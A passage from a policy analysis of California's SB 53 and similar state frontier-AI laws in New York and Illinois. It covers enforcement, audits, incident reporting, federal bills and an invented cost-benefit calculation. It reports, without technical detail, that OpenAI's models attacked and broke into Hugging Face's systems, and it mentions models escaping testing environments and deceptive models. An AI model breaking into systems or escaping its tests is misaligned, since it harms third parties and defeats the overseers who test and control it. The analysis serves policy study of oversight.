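No fine under SB 53 has become public. In February, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the act when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law. One obstacle may be uncertainty about what counts as breaking a company's own framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called legally unclear before the act took effect.

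California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes two claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both rest on laws much older than SB 53, so Bonta did not need a frontier AI law to sue. A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the competition law, because that law also bans illegal business practices.

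The Carnegie Endowment's study of the first year, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), judges SB 53 by whether it produces evidence for later policy. It calls the act "a critical first step" and advises California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. The study's contributors include people who helped design California's approach, so their support is unsurprising, and their concern about incident reporting carries more weight.

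By that standard, SB 53's public results on incidents are poor. The public learned about the largest known incident from the victim and then from OpenAI, which chose to disclose it. The confidential reports may contain more, but outsiders cannot use them to judge the law.

### What companies already did without a state law

Even the parts of SB 53 that companies visibly follow changed less than they might appear to. According to the state's own reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the major developers had already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Twenty companies have signed the May 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise not to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks.

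A law is useful because companies can abandon their promises. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the act basically just requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

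Companies that sell in Europe also have duties under the EU AI Act. They can show that they comply by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports. The European rules are broader in several ways, according to CSIS:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the main safety duties | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
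| Risks covered | Weapons, crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The difference in thresholds affects how many models a law covers. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, and companies often keep their computing figures secret, so California's law may cover more models than Epoch AI listed.

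The EU rules set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so they might have covered some incidents that SB 53 does not. But EU enforcement had not begun when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. European companies send their frameworks to the AI Office. California's main additions were requiring developers to publish theirs and letting an American official sue.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes one set of disclosures that companies could use for SB 53, New York's law and the EU code. If that works, another state that required the same disclosures would add little to companies' costs or to what the public learns.

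### What audits and rulemaking could have changed

The Hugging Face attack is a test case for Illinois's audit requirement, although the first audits are not due until 2028. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Under the Illinois requirement, an auditor would have had to check whether OpenAI followed those policies if they were part of its published framework.

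An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the company cannot exclude its own framework from review. The investigators who examined the attack had less freedom. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study only June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

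An audit might not have prevented the attack, because auditors visit once a year and do not approve individual tests. Expecting an audit could have made OpenAI more careful, and the audit report could have given the public a fuller account. Neither benefit is certain, since the company could have redacted much of the report.

The benefit would also reach people outside Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with Europe's data protection law. An audit of OpenAI's framework for Illinois is in practice also an audit of its California framework. For the same reason, a second state with an identical audit requirement would add far less than Illinois did.

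New York's most useful addition may be its oversight office, which can issue regulations that require more reporting. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, the office could make companies report escapes from testing environments even if nobody is hurt, without waiting for the legislature. Arnold and Llerena recommend narrow rulemaking authority of this kind because governments will learn over time which incidents matter. It is not yet clear whether New York's office will use this power.

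### When a second enforcer helps

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is currently an active enforcer. He opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena at the end of that month and sued in November. A second enforcer would be most valuable if California's were passive. A future attorney general might be less interested, or might lack the staff to pursue several companies at once.

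Iowa and Pennsylvania have acted without a frontier AI law. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and said the company might have broken consumer protection law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general announced that he was joining a 15-state coalition (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

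Consumer protection law works best when a company has misled someone. It does not require a company to publish a framework or report an incident, so a frontier law gives an attorney general something more specific to enforce. But if the law copies SB 53's incident list, that attorney general will face the same doubts as California's about what companies have to report.

A copy offers better protection against court rulings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has already ruled against the state's social media disclosure law. If it struck down parts of SB 53 on similar grounds, its decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Companies would have to challenge those states' laws separately and might lose. But judges elsewhere could find the Ninth Circuit's reasoning persuasive, and a Supreme Court ruling would affect every law with the same wording.

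### Did the federal clauses come from the states?

State laws might matter most by influencing federal legislation, even if Congress later overrides them. We can test this by checking whether distinctive clauses in the federal bills appeared first in a state bill or law.

Incident reporting provides good evidence of what each additional state law is worth. SB 53 already contained both the single-incident rule and the duty to report deceptive models that appear in the July FRONTIER Act. New York and Illinois repeated these provisions, but federal drafters could have taken them from SB 53 alone, so little of the wording can be credited to the later laws.

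The audit provisions in the draft Great American AI Act do not seem to have come from Illinois. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on June 4, a month before Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315. CSIS traces the draft's licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, to laws in Virginia and Connecticut, although Virginia's law only told a commission to study the idea. A California bill had also proposed such organizations in 2025.

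By July, the federal FRONTIER Act described auditors' qualifications in nearly the same words as Illinois's SB 315. This is the clearest sign that an additional state law changed a federal bill, and it involved a duty that California's and New York's laws did not impose.

Illinois's effect on whether Congress would require audits at all is harder to show. The June draft already included them, and Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October companies were starting to adopt a safety framework that President Trump had laid out. The Hugging Face attack gave Congress another reason to want outside checks. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act have no precedent in any state law.

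Matching laws in several states could still influence Congress by making the template seem normal or by making companies want a single federal rule. CSIS considers the June draft perhaps the clearest sign of convergence between the states and Congress. But state officials can lobby Congress even if their state hasn't passed a law. In September, 25 attorneys general urged Congress to require federal safety testing and preserve stronger state laws, and most were from states with no frontier law.

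### Learning from the same few companies

CSIS describes the states as test beds for AI policy. Researchers can usually compare places that adopted a rule with places that did not. That comparison is difficult for frontier AI laws because a company trains the same models for every state. If OpenAI's testing became safer in 2028, researchers could not easily separate the effect of Illinois's audits from that of New York's regulator, the EU or the company's concern for its reputation.

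Researchers can compare the documents that different state laws require. For example, they could check a company's transparency report against its Illinois audit report to see what the company left out. This works only if the laws differ and the documents are public. Three states that collect the same confidential summaries will learn little more than one state would, especially since some state laws restrict officials from sharing them, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

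The clearest lesson so far is that SB 53's incident list is too narrow. One state's experience was enough to show it.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how these sources of value combine. All of its numbers are invented, and it leaves out what states might learn.

Suppose a second enforcer is worth 2 points to the public and an audit requirement is worth 8. A copy of SB 53 is then worth 2 points while in force, and a law that also requires audits is worth 10 while in force. Suppose a federal audit requirement would be worth 40 points because federal auditors would have stronger powers. Suppose also that a state audit law raises the chance of a federal requirement by 20 percentage points, and that a copy of SB 53 raises it by 2.5 percentage points by adding slightly to the pressure on Congress.

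To keep the calculation short, assume that Congress either does nothing or passes a federal law that overrides the states. If the probability of preemption is *p*, a state law's expected value is:

(1 − *p*) × value while in force + *p* × increase in the chance of federal audits × 40

The audit law, with a 60 percent chance of preemption, is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 40, or 8.8 points. If it has no effect on the federal text, the second term is zero and the law is worth 4 points.

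| Invented scenario | Copy of SB 53 | Law with audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of preemption, no federal effect | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 60% chance of preemption, no federal effect | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 10% chance of preemption, with federal effect | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| 60% chance of preemption, with federal effect | 1.4 | 8.8 |

The audit law is worth at least five times as much as the copy in every row. This result depends mainly on the assumption that audits are worth four times as much as a second enforcer. If auditors only confirmed what companies had already published, the 8 points and most of the 40 would shrink toward zero, and the two columns would be nearly equal. Nobody will have good evidence on this before the first Illinois reports appear.

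Federal influence adds less than a tenth to the audit law's value at low odds of preemption but more than doubles it at high odds. The 20-point increase is probably too high, because the evidence from Congress is stronger for Illinois's effect on wording than for its effect on the decision to require audits. With a 5-point increase, the audit law would be worth 5.2 at high odds of preemption, still well above the copy's value.

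The leading December bills do not fit the simplified choice because they would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of them passed, a state audit law would keep some of its direct value, though it would keep less if federal auditors were already checking the same things.

### Could weak standards become permanent?

A state law that copies California's could do more harm than good if it made a weak standard harder to replace. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward it once California had settled on a text. If Congress then copied the states, a compromise that California's governor was willing to sign in 2025 could become national law.

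The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned against this outcome. It objected that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. That analysis assessed the act's text before there were any results, but little in the first year has contradicted it.

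Some critics think a stricter law would have prepared California better. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress on his AI record at the time, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But SB 1047 also tied incident reports to an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether that bill covered the attack too.

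Events since July are the best evidence against the lock-in objection. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a state report recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and wider incident reporting. It also proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with audits and a shutdown requirement.

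These are still recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. It also took an alarming attack to prompt them, and states can't depend on such events to keep their laws up to date. Every state that has copied SB 53's incident list will have to correct it separately, unless it has a regulator who can add to the list, as New York does. A new state could reduce the risk of lock-in by giving an agency similar powers, or by setting a date for the legislature to review the law.

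Others would prefer that states leave the law as it is. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That is a reasonable argument against detailed technical standards but a weaker one against wider incident reporting, because models have now broken into other companies' systems, and states find out which risks are real through these reports.

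### Costs to companies and advocates

Additional laws may also impose conflicting requirements on companies, though most of the differences so far are manageable. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours for New York also meets California's usual 15-day deadline, and one framework can satisfy several states. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a company could also use California's federal-equivalence clause for incident reports by declaring its intention to the state, but only after the state designates a suitable federal standard. This concern is stronger when states require different work, as Massachusetts would with its proposed evaluations.

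These laws mostly don't apply to smaller firms. But those that train a frontier model still have SB 53's lighter duties, and a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model may be unsure whether the laws cover it. Each state that copies SB 53 repeats that uncertainty. Legislators could remove most of it by saying clearly who is responsible for a modified model, which Illinois tried and failed to do.

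Audit laws can also affect small evaluators. CSIS worries that the laws' duties and penalties could discourage independent researchers from entering the field. Illinois partly avoids this by letting developers hire large accounting firms that bring in specialists, but the accounting firms may then get most of the work.

Lobbying for another state law also uses money that advocates could spend elsewhere. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, but the frontier provisions did not get out of committee. The groups might have achieved more by spending that money in California, where fixing the incident list would affect every covered company, or in New York, where they could ask the new office to use its power over reporting.

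With low odds of preemption and no federal effect, the invented numbers make an audit bill worth five times as much as a copy. The audit bill is then the better use of the same budget if it is more than a fifth as likely to pass. Audits may make a bill harder to pass, but bills without them still failed in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

Lobbying in those states could have had benefits beyond the laws enacted. The SAFE AI Act's one formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, represents Utah, where the two groups had campaigned months before. If the campaign helped persuade her, it may have been worth more than a state law that duplicated California's. But she has not publicly credited it, and she could just as easily have been responding to the summer's attacks.
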